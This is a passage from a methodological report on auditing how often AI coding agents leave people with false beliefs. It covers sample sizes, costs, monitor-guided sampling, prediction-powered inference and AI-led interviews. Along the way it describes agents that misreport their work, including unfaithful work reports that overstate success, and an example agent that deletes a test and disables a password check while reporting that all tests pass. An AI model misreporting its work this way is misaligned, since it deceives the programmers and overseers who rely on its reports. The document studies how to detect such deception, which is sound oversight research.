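People do not always act on what they say, so an investigator may prefer to infer beliefs from choices. This is the natural way to measure acceptance, which is belief understood in terms of how people act. But choices depend on what people want as well as what they believe. Schotter and Trevino illustrate this with an argument by the economist Charles Manski about a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer may offer half because they value fairness or because they expect the other player to reject anything less.

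A bet removes the effect of many of these preferences. The investigator can repeat the earlier choice between a bet on the bug and a ticket for the same prize, raising the ticket's chance of winning from 10% to 90%. A programmer who prefers the bet at 80% but not at 90% probably puts the chance of winning it between 80% and 90%. The answer doesn't depend on how bad it would be to accept a broken change. But some people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which would make their belief look lower than it is. Others may suspect that an investigator who offers a bet on the bug knows something they don't. Having to repair the bug can also distort the answer, as it can under the binarized rule.

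The investigator can instead find out how much the programmer would pay for a check that reveals whether the bug is fixed. Suppose that accepting a good change gains $10, accepting a broken one loses $40, and the programmer's belief that the change is good is $p$. At $p = 0.9$, accepting without a check is worth $5 on average. With the check, the programmer would accept only a good change, which is worth $9 on average, so the check is worth $4. In general, its value in dollars is

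$$W(p) = \begin{cases} 10p & \text{if } p < 0.8,\\ 40(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 0.8. \end{cases}$$

The check is worth most at a belief of 0.8, where the choice between accepting and rejecting the change is closest. A programmer with a belief of 0.4 would also pay $4, because the check might reveal a good change they would otherwise reject, so the investigator needs to know what the programmer would do without the check. To get an honest price, the investigator can use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism in its original form. The programmer states the most they would pay, and the investigator draws a price at random and sells them the check at that price if it is no higher than the stated amount.

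Even then, the investigator must know what a mistake would cost the programmer. Suppose three programmers would each accept the change without a check, but would pay at most $4 for one. If a broken change would cost them $10, $40 and $100, the probabilities they give to the change working are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.96. People who dislike risk or are curious will often pay more than the loss they expect a check to prevent, and an employee who can charge the check to the company may pay almost any price.

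The least intrusive measure is whether the programmer opens the changed files before accepting, because an investigator can record this without asking a question that might prompt the programmer to look. If inspecting the files takes $5 worth of time and reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when $W(p)$ is above 5, which happens when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.875. Someone who accepts without looking therefore seems to have a belief of at least 0.875. But an expert who can inspect the files in $1 worth of time should do so up to a belief of 0.975. If this expert and a novice who needs $5 worth of time both have a belief of 0.9, only the expert will inspect the files, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the expert trusts the agent less. Some programmers also inspect every change because their employer requires it, and others never do because they are in a hurry.

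Random assignment can help separate belief from these other influences. In the earlier example, the misleading report had a net false-belief rate of 40 percentage points. Suppose 80% of its readers accept the change, 30 points more than the 50% of those who read the accurate report. If the misleading report affected acceptance only by changing what people believed about the bug, there were about 75 extra acceptances for every 100 programmers it misled ($30/40 = 0.75$).

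The ratio would be too high if some readers of the accurate report thought the bug was gone but rejected the change because they objected to deleting tests. The investigator can check for this by comparing acceptance rates between the two groups among programmers who give the same probability that the bug is fixed. However, the programmers who give that answer after one report may differ from those who give it after the other. If 80% of each group accepted the change, the false belief would not have affected this decision, and correcting it would not by itself have kept the broken code out of use.

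## Sample sizes and costs of random belief audits

An investigator can use a *belief audit* to estimate how often an agent leaves people with false beliefs. The audit consists of asking observers what they believe about a sample of the agent's sessions.

In a good audit, the investigator selects sessions at random so that the results apply to all the agent's work. They also randomly assign observers to either the agent's report or an accurate account, so that the net false-belief rate measures the report's effect. An investigator who audits only the sessions that users complained about can learn whether the reports from those sessions misled people, but not how often the agent's reports mislead people overall.

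For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported error rates on conversations it had chosen because existing models handled them poorly, and warned that these rates did not represent average traffic. Estimating how often something happens requires a representative sample. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted estimates based on conversations broadly representative of real use.

### How many people to ask

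Let $p_0$ be the share of the comparison group that holds the false belief, and $p_1$ the share among people who read the agent's report. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

Investigators usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The *power* of a study is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so for 80% power the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

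$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

To detect a rise in false belief from 10% to 15%, the investigator therefore needs about 683 people in each group. (A slightly different version of the formula, in *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations, gives 686.)

With only 100 people in each group, the investigator would have a 19% chance of detecting the same rise. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the agent is honest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons of chatbots. If people prefer one chatbot 56% of the time, researchers need about 731 judgments to detect the preference, so 500 judgments that show no significant preference are too few to conclude that the chatbots are equally good.

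### Dilution

These calculations use the average over all sessions, and an agent may deceive people in only a few of them. Say that 10% of people hold a false belief after an honest session and 60% after a deceptive one. If 1% of sessions are deceptive, the average is

$$0.99 \times 10\% + 0.01 \times 60\% = 10.5\%.$$

The deception is as effective as before in the sessions where it occurs, but the audit now has to detect a rise of half a percentage point. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the audit needs about a hundred times as many people to detect deception that is ten times rarer.

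| Share of sessions that are deceptive | Average false belief | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 11 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 1% | 10.5% | about 58,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | about 5.7 million |

How serious this problem is depends on what the investigator is looking for. Careless or overconfident reports are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from randomly sampled real sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, 69% overstated the success of the work. If unfaithful reports raised false belief among their readers from 10% to 30% on average, about 330 people per group would be enough to detect the effect. But Yang and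 colleagues compared reports with records and did not question any readers, so the real effect on belief could be smaller or larger.

Severe cases are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, though severe problems were more common in personal areas such as relationships. Comparing averages would not detect cases this rare, so an investigator would have to look for the individual sessions.

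### Looking for individual sessions

If one session in a thousand is deceptive, the chance that $n$ randomly selected sessions include none is $0.999^n$. This falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 2,995, so an investigator who wants a 95% chance of including at least one deceptive session has to select about 3,000.

If the investigator checks $n$ sessions and finds no deceptive ones, the same calculation puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as a standard way to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a drug trial. If none of 300 sessions is deceptive, the rate is probably below 1%. An agent that completes a million sessions a month could still have thousands of deceptive ones.

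The rule assumes that the investigator recognises every deceptive session. If the investigator recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Honest sessions can also look deceptive. Suppose an investigator shows each report to ten programmers and flags the session if at least four hold the false belief. With the rates given above, this flags 94.5% of deceptive sessions and 1.3% of honest ones. If one session in a thousand is deceptive, 10,000 sessions will produce about 9 correct flags and 128 false alarms, so about 7% of the flagged sessions will be deceptive.

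The investigator can show each of the 137 flagged reports to ten new programmers and apply the same rule. About 9 deceptive sessions and 2 honest ones should remain. This takes 1,370 more people, compared with 100,000 in the first round. However, the second panel removes only false alarms caused by chance. An honest but confusing report will probably mislead both panels, so someone should read the log before accusing the agent of deceit.

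### Many people, one session

Ten programmers who read the same report do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence about the agent. If the report is confusing, most of them may be wrong for the same reason. The *intracluster correlation* $\rho$ measures this similarity, from 0 if people who read the same report are no more alike than others to 1 if they always give the same answer. With $m$ people per session, the investigator has to multiply the sample size by the *design effect*,

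$$1 + \rho(m-1).$$

According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intracluster correlations are between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, an investigator who assigns 20 people to each session needs 4.8 times as many people, or about 3,280 per group instead of 683. If everyone who reads the same report gives the same answer, asking a second reader of that report adds no information.

Researchers often underestimate this effect when they evaluate language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding by Miller that standard errors can more than triple once researchers account for repeated samples of the same item. When that happens, they need over nine times as much data to reach the precision they thought they had.

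Clustering also raises the upper limit given by the rule of three. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports no harm from repeated dental treatments. With no harmful events, the researchers could not estimate how correlated the outcomes of one child's treatments were, so they calculated upper limits on the rate of harm for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. An investigator who audits ten sessions from each of 300 projects and finds no deception can do the same, which gives upper limits of 0.1%, 0.55% and 1% on the rate of deception.

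Studies disagree about how many people should judge each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating more documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make some comparisons between models more reproducible. In a belief audit with a fixed number of people, assigning one person to each session gives the most precise average. An investigator who wants to know which sessions misled people needs several people per session. This may also be cheaper, because establishing the truth about each session costs money.

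Investigators can also save on recruitment by having each programmer judge many sessions. But a trusting programmer will tend to be trusting in every session, so those answers are correlated too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits increased the budget needed for significant results. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

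### Many propositions

An investigator who tests 20 independent propositions at the 5% level has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of at least one false alarm, even if the agent misled nobody. The investigator can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20 and requiring each result to be significant at the 0.25% level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 1,300 people per group instead of 683. The investigator can avoid this increase by naming one main proposition in advance, such as "the bug has been fixed", and treating surprising answers to the others as leads for a later audit.

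### A budget

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends that researchers pay participants at least $12 an hour, and lists a 42.857% fee for companies. At that minimum, a ten-minute questionnaire costs a company $2.86 per layperson. Working programmers will expect more. At an assumed $60 an hour, each costs $14.29 with the fee. Establishing what happened in a session and writing the accurate account costs $100 per session, assuming an expert needs an hour and charges $100.

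The table shows the cost of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with an intracluster correlation of 0.1. One group reads the agent's reports and the other reads accurate accounts of the same sessions.

| Programmers per session in each group | Sessions | Programmers in total | Cost of experts | Cost of programmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 1,366 | $68,300 | $19,500 | $87,800 |
| 6 | 171 | 2,052 | $17,100 | $29,300 | $46,400 |
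| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | $10,000 | $57,100 | $67,100 |

The middle option is cheapest because it divides the expert's work among several programmers without asking too many of them about the same report. These figures are probably a little high, since harder tasks confuse both groups, and differences in difficulty partly cancel when the groups read about the same sessions. For a product aimed at laypeople, 2,052 participants would cost about $5,900. Real users don't need to be recruited, but few may respond.

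If only 1% of sessions are deceptive, the same design with six programmers per group costs about $3.9 million. Even the smaller audit has further costs. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, assumes that a rater can judge 25 responses an hour. At that speed, if two people each categorised one open answer from all 2,052 programmers, the work would take 164 hours in total and cost about $9,800 at $60 an hour. Managers, software and offices would add to the cost. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an in-person American tax audit costs $6,418 on average, of which only 19% pays for the hours that officers spend on enforcement.

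### Auditing suspicious sessions more often

An investigator can save money by concentrating on sessions that look suspicious, such as those in which the agent deleted a file without mentioning it. For example, suppose an agent has completed 100,000 sessions, 1,000 of them deceptive, and an automated monitor marks 5,000 as suspicious, including 800 of the deceptive ones. If the investigator can audit 1,000 sessions, a purely random sample will contain about 10 deceptive ones. A sample of 500 from the suspicious group and 500 from the rest will contain about 81.

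Suspicious sessions were more likely to be selected, so the 8.1% rate of deception in the sample overstates the rate across all sessions. To correct for this, the investigator weights each session by the inverse of its chance of selection, a method called *Horvitz-Thompson estimation*. Each session from the suspicious group stands for 10 sessions, and each of the others stands for 190. The 80 deceptive sessions from the suspicious group and the one from the other group give an estimate of 80 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 990 deceptive sessions, close to the true 1,000. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a random sample.

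Sampling even more heavily from the suspicious group can make the estimate worse. If the investigator takes 900 sessions from that group and 100 from the larger group, they will find about 144 deceptive ones, but the standard error rises to 0.44 points. This is because each sampled session from the larger group represents 950 sessions, so a single deceptive one changes the estimate greatly.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) found a similar trade-off in data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The study used returns that the IRS had audited at random between 2006 and 2014, and simulated audits in which several algorithms each chose 600 returns a year. One version of the study's own method, which selected risky returns more often and reweighted the results, found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random selection. Its estimates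 of average underreporting remained unbiased but varied more, with a standard deviation of 24.5% of the true value instead of 14.7%. An algorithm that chose only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found slightly more tax, but estimates from its model were off by an average of 16%.

Reweighting works only if every session has some chance of selection and the investigator knows that chance. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) could not reweight Italian tax audits because the tax authority keeps its criteria for choosing firms confidential, and had to rely on assumptions about how the selection worked. An investigator should record each session's probability of selection when drawing the sample.

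### Using earlier measurements and stopping early

An investigator can reduce the required sample by adjusting for earlier measurements that predict people's answers, such as programmers' ratings of their trust in coding agents when they joined the panel. If a measurement has a correlation of $r$ with the answers, adjustment reduces the required sample by a fraction $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 683 people per group to about 512. The measurement should come from well before the audit, since a question just beforehand can make people wary. Adjusting for a model's predictions of people's answers can reduce the sample in a similar way.

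An investigator comparing two agents can give both the same tasks and compare the results task by task, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful in evaluations of language models.

An investigator can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but only with a stopping rule designed for this. Someone who tests for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, controls this risk. After each session, the investigator divides the probability of the results so far under an unacceptable rate of deception by their probability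 under an acceptable rate.

If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%, each deceptive session multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10, and each honest one multiplies it by about 0.991. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real problem, the investigator raises the alarm if the ratio reaches 16 and clears the agent if it falls to 0.21. The investigator therefore clears the agent after 173 honest sessions in a row. If a deceptive session turns up before then, a second one triggers the alarm unless the investigator has seen more than 202 honest sessions by that point. A fixed-sample test with similar error rates takes about 300 sessions, whereas an agent with the acceptable rate has an 84% chance of passing this test after only 173.

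### What random tax audits show

Tax authorities have long used random audits to estimate how much people misreport. Advani, Elming and Shaw (*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, 2019) studied a British programme that audited about 0.04% of self-assessment taxpayers at random each year, in addition to the 2.8% whom officials targeted. Of about 35,000 completed random audits, 36% found unpaid tax.

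Large underpayments were rare but accounted for much of the unpaid tax. Among the people who owed tax, 60% owed £1,000 or less and accounted for 9% of the total, while the 4% who owed more than £10,000 accounted for over 42%. Those who owed more than £10,000 made up about 1.4% of everyone audited, so a random sample of 300 would have included about four of them. An audit of an AI agent could have the same weakness. If it counts every false belief equally, its results may mostly reflect harmless exaggerations and provide very little information about the few false beliefs that lead to serious damage.

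US tax audits show how auditors' mistakes affect the estimates. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), IRS auditors found underreporting by individuals worth $145 billion a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion after estimating what the best auditors would have found in every case. GAO noted that the adjustment could be too high or too low, because all auditors may miss some kinds of underreporting and some may see it where there is none. Similarly, an expert who overlooks a deleted test will record the programmer's false belief as true. Several experts can independently examine the same agent's log to check the results, whereas the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

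Random audits are also slow and easy to cut. The IRS sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years, and 2,500 of those are now returns with a high predicted underpayment. The agency published its estimates for 2014 to 2016 six years after the period ended. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projection for 2022 still relied on audits from that period, and that the update due in autumn 2025 was late. AI developers replace their models far more often than every six years, so an equally slow belief audit would describe a model that had already been replaced.

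Audits can also change behaviour. Advani and colleagues compared people selected for random audits with similar people who were not. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years, and the extra tax was worth 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered. In the version published in 2023, they attribute 60% to 65% of audit revenue to this change in reporting. In the United States, Boning and colleagues found that people paid more for up to 14 years after a random audit, and that the extra tax was worth about 3.2 times the amount first recovered.

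In Britain, only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. The effect lasted longer for stable income, such as pensions, than for income from self-employment. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by giving the authority information that makes later misreporting easier to spot, rather than by making people more afraid of audits. Both studies measured the effect of being audited, so they do not show how much the possibility of an audit deters everyone else.

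Investigating one of an AI agent's sessions makes the agent more honest only if its developer uses the findings to retrain it, change its instructions or monitor the tasks on which it misled people. But correcting the model can change how it reports its work in every later session, whereas a tax audit changes the behaviour of one taxpayer.

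## Combining human answers with model predictions

An audit with hundreds of programmers can cost tens of thousands of dollars and still cover only a tiny share of an agent's sessions. For a few cents per session, a language model could read every session's log and report and predict whether a programmer who sees the report will hold a false belief. But an investigator who treated these predictions as programmers' answers would also accept the model's mistakes about programmers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements.

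### Correcting the average prediction

Suppose the investigator picks $n$ sessions at random and questions one programmer about each. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the programmer holds the false belief and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the model's prediction of $Y_i$. For another $N$ sessions, the investigator has only predictions. The estimated rate of false belief is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

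the average prediction plus the average gap between people and predictions. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, with predictions from any machine-learning model. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the gaps and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the predictions. Predictions are cheap, so $N$ can be large enough to make the second term negligible. The precision then depends on how much the gaps vary.

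Suppose 90 of 300 programmers hold the false belief. The model correctly predicted it for 72 of them and wrongly predicted it for 4 of the other 210. It predicted 76 false beliefs in total, 14 fewer than the actual number, or 4.7% of the 300 programmers. If the model predicts a false belief in 26% of 100,000 other sessions, adding 4.7 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 30.7%.

The gaps have a variance of about 0.071, compared with 0.21 for the answers themselves. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends 3.0 points either side of the estimate, compared with 5.2 points using the 300 answers alone. Without the model, the investigator would need about 880 programmers for the same precision, roughly three times as many. At the earlier prices of $100 for an expert and $14.29 for a programmer, using the model saves about $66,000, before paying $5,000 for 100,000 predictions at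 five cents each.

A refinement, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), multiplies every prediction by a weight $\lambda$, which the investigator estimates from the data to make the variance as small as possible. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the model. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight reduces the number of human answers needed to about

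$$1 - r^2$$

of the usual number, where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning studies. In the example, $r$ is about 0.82, so the investigator needs about 32% of the usual number.

To estimate a net false-belief rate, the investigator has to correct the model's predictions separately for people who read the agent's report and people who read the accurate account. If the correlation between predictions and human answers is 0.82 in both groups, detecting a rise in false beliefs from 10% to 15% takes about 220 people per group instead of 683.

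### Poor predictors

A poor predictor doesn't bias the estimate. If the model underestimates the rate of false beliefs by 10 points on average, the first term of the formula is 10 points too low, and the second term adds those 10 points back on average. If the model always predicts 0, the estimate is simply the average of the human answers.

However, a poor predictor can make the original method less precise. If the model tossed a coin for each session, the variance of the gaps would be 0.46, and the investigator would need more than twice as many programmers as without the model. The weight $\lambda$ largely prevents this by shrinking towards zero when predictions are uninformative. The weighted method can still lose precision in small samples, because the investigator has to estimate $\lambda$. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result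 for normally distributed data that the weighted method is more precise than human answers alone only if the correlation is stronger than $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.2 with 27 answers.

Predictions that are usually correct do not always reduce the number of human answers needed, either. If 5% of programmers hold the false belief, a model that always predicts that they don't is right 95% of the time but saves no answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a more general limit for yes-or-no judgements. If a model's judgements are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system under evaluation succeeds, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human answers by more than half. In a belief audit, the agent succeeds when the programmer does not end up with the false belief. More honest agents succeed more often, so auditing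 them requires a more accurate predictor. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the predictor has to be right more than 95% of the time to save more than half of the answers.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the correction on human ratings of machine translations. The 95% confidence intervals computed only from a language model judge's scores contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. When two systems handle the same inputs, the number of human ratings saved depends on how well the model predicts the *difference* between the two systems' ratings. A model that predicts which coding tasks confuse people, but not which of two agents confuses them more, would be little help in comparing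 those agents.

### When the correction fails

The correction requires the average gap between human answers and model predictions to be the same in the sessions with human answers as in the rest. Random selection ensures this. Suppose the investigator instead emails every user, and people without the false belief are twice as likely to reply. If the true rate is 30%, only 18% of those who reply will hold the false belief. With the model from the example, the corrected estimate would be about 27%. This is much closer to the true rate because the model's predictions partly identify who has been misled, but collecting more replies in the same way would not remove the remaining error.

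Song and colleagues simulated this problem with housing price data by making expensive homes more likely to have a known price. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the standard analysis of the known prices alone. An investigator who deliberately asks about a larger share of suspicious sessions can avoid this bias with Horvitz-Thompson estimation, which here means weighting each gap between a person's answer and the model's prediction by the inverse of the session's probability of being selected.

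The investigator also must not train the predictor on the answers used to correct it. A model that has memorised 300 answers will show almost no gap between prediction and answer in those sessions, however wrong it is about the others. In another simulation, Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 homes and then used 1,000 of the same homes for the correction. For three of the four quantities estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. If the investigator has no other training data, they can divide the answers into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

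A change in the agent can make an old correction useless. Suppose a new version of the coding agent writes long reports that mention the deleted test near the end. The model bases its predictions on the full report, as if programmers read every line, so its average prediction falls from 26% to 5%. Adding the old gap of 4.7 points gives an estimate of about 10%. If programmers only skim the reports, the true rate may still be 30%, and running the model on more sessions would not correct the estimate. The investigator can keep the predictor but needs new human answers for the new version.

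### How well models predict changes in belief

Published tests have found correlations well below the 0.82 in the example. Shen and colleagues tested four models on the 1,035 advice conversations from their study of hidden incentives. In that study, they had also varied whether the incentive was harmful or benign and whether GPT-4o tailored its advice to the person. They gave each model the transcript, the belief statement and the person's initial rating, and asked it to predict the final rating on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table applies the $1-r^2$ rule to their results.

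| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Human answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 points | −1.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 points | +2.8 points | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 points | +2.1 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 points | −0.1 points | 15% |

GPT-4o underestimated the average change, and Llama and Gemini overestimated it. These average errors are small and easy to correct, but the errors for individuals are much larger. Changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22, hardly worse than GPT-4o's. Giving the models information about people's age, personality and values did not consistently improve their predictions.

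The predictions were least accurate when GPT-4o had a benign incentive and tailored its advice, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. GPT-4o's own predictions were most accurate when it had a harmful incentive and tailored its advice, with a correlation of 0.54. Shen and colleagues suggest that more obvious attempts at influence are easier to predict. If so, a predictor would reduce the need for human answers least when an agent misleads people subtly.

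Software for detecting manipulative language was much worse at predicting belief change. Shen and colleagues tested nine scores from four existing approaches. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 with the size of the change, and the best, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

Even the modest correlations in the table may be too optimistic for an audit, because the models' input included each person's initial rating. An investigator would not have that rating for sessions whose users had not been questioned. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that including it makes a great difference. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models, including GPT-5.2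 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from a profile of demographics and personality.

When the models were given a person's real initial view, their predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and only one model had a significant bias in one direction. When they had to predict the initial view as well, all six failed to reproduce people's final views. Their simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, had the smallest average error, so a more capable model is not always a better predictor.

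*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on a simpler question, whether a reply to an online post would change the mind of the post's author. The models agreed only slightly with the human labels. Some models were too resistant to the arguments, and others were too receptive.

These studies were mostly about opinions, and it may be easier to predict what a programmer will conclude from "all tests pass". Investigators can check this by calculating the correlation from the human answers they collect.

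### A model in the listener's place

The belief misalignment measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used to train a more honest seller also relies on a language model's estimates of what the buyer believes. Let $\phi_k$ be 1 if the house has feature $k$ and 0 if not, and let $b_{t,k}$ be the buyer's estimated belief in that feature after the seller's turn $t$. For a dialogue in which the seller speaks $m$ times, belief misalignment is

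$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_k |\phi_k - b_{m,k}| - \sum_k |\phi_k - b_{0,k}|\right).$$

If the house has no garage and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over four turns, that change adds 0.1 to the total. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 over the same number of turns subtracts 0.1. An older measure, deceptive regret, counts every change in belief, including changes towards the truth.

Human annotators' ratings of deceptiveness had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with deceptive regret, and 0.61 with the number of false statements. By the $1-r^2$ rule, using belief misalignment could reduce the number of ratings needed to estimate how deceptive a set of dialogues seems to outsiders by about 62%, but this figure does not apply to buyers' beliefs. The theory behind the measure assumes a naive listener who takes almost every stated fact as true, whereas a real buyer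 may distrust a seller. Researchers could test the measure by having people play the buyer and state a probability for each feature.

### When the predictor shares the agent's mistake

In the earlier example of a faulty observer model, the coding agent assumed that the programmer inspects every changed file, so it predicted that deleting the test would mislead nobody. If the investigator's predictor comes from the same language model, it may make the same assumption and also predict no false belief. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the programmer knows about the deletion.

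When an agent avoids actions that its observer model predicts will cause false beliefs, the false beliefs it still causes tend to be ones the model fails to predict. A predictor that misses the same false beliefs could therefore be accurate in ordinary sessions but wrong in most sessions where the agent misleads someone.

Human answers can reveal the predictor's error. If the predictor gives 0 for every session and 30% of the programmers hold the false belief, correcting the predictions with the programmers' answers raises the estimate from 0% to 30%. But because the predictions never vary, the investigator needs to ask as many programmers as if there were no predictor.

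Rare cases are harder to catch. Suppose the agent misleads programmers in one session in a thousand and the predictor misses every case. A random sample of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The investigator would find no gap between the predictions and the human answers, estimate the rate at zero and calculate a margin of error of zero. The formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the sample contains no cases. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate, based on the 300 human answers. Adding 100,000 predictions that nobody was misled cannot safely lower that limit, because the predictions may all depend on the same wrong assumption.

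A predictor from another developer may make different errors, but this is not guaranteed. Pohl and colleagues tested six models from five companies, and all of them changed their simulated views too often and by too little.

Investigators should also question people about sessions that the predictor does not flag. If the predictor assumes that programmers inspect every changed file, it will not flag the sessions that would prove it wrong.

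## Interviews conducted by AI

Researchers need answers from real people to correct predictions of what people believe, and the most informative answers are often in people's own words. But human interviewers are expensive, and a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow for asking what someone meant by a vague reply. Some researchers now use language models to conduct the interviews.

### From topic guide to coded answer

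An AI interviewer works from a *topic guide*, which lists the main questions in order, with notes on their purpose and examples of follow-ups. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides the work among several language-model agents. Classification agents decide whether the person has already answered the next main question, whether they have refused to answer, and whether there have been enough follow-ups. A reformulation agent can adapt a main question to what the person has said, and a probing agent writes the follow-ups. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) adds a supervisor, a second model that monitors the conversation and suggests where it should go next.

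Suppose the first main question is "What did the agent do, and how do things stand now?" and the programmer types that the agent "sorted out" the tests. The probing agent can ask what they mean by "sorted out". If they reply that the agent found the bug and corrected it, the probing agent moves on to the next main question. Afterwards, a person or another model *codes* the transcript, assigning each answer to a category such as "believes the bug is fixed", "doubts it" or "unclear".

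### Beliefs that nobody thought to ask about

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues argue in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) that a conversation can go beyond the responses a survey's designers anticipated. In the example of the agent that also turned off the check for saved passwords, the programmer might say they will release the program tonight. The interviewer can then ask what makes them comfortable doing so. If they answer that the tests pass and that the project would have blocked any saved passwords, the investigator has found a false belief that they had not listed in advance.

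These interviews can reveal false beliefs but can't show how common they are. If 8 of 100 programmers mention the password check, the other 92 may believe the same thing but have had no reason to bring it up. To find out how common the belief is, the investigator has to ask everyone in a new group the same question about it.

Conversation can also separate people who give the same answer for different reasons. Three programmers might all put the probability that the bug is fixed at 90%, one because the report said that all tests pass, one because they skimmed the changed files, and one because the agent has never let them down. An investigator would need to improve the report for the first programmer, but a better report might not help the third. (These explanations can't replace a comparison group.)

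### Comparisons with human interviewers and surveys

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers. In the study, 41 university students did a text interview about seeking help with their studies, led either by an AI system or by one of two trained but non-expert people. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

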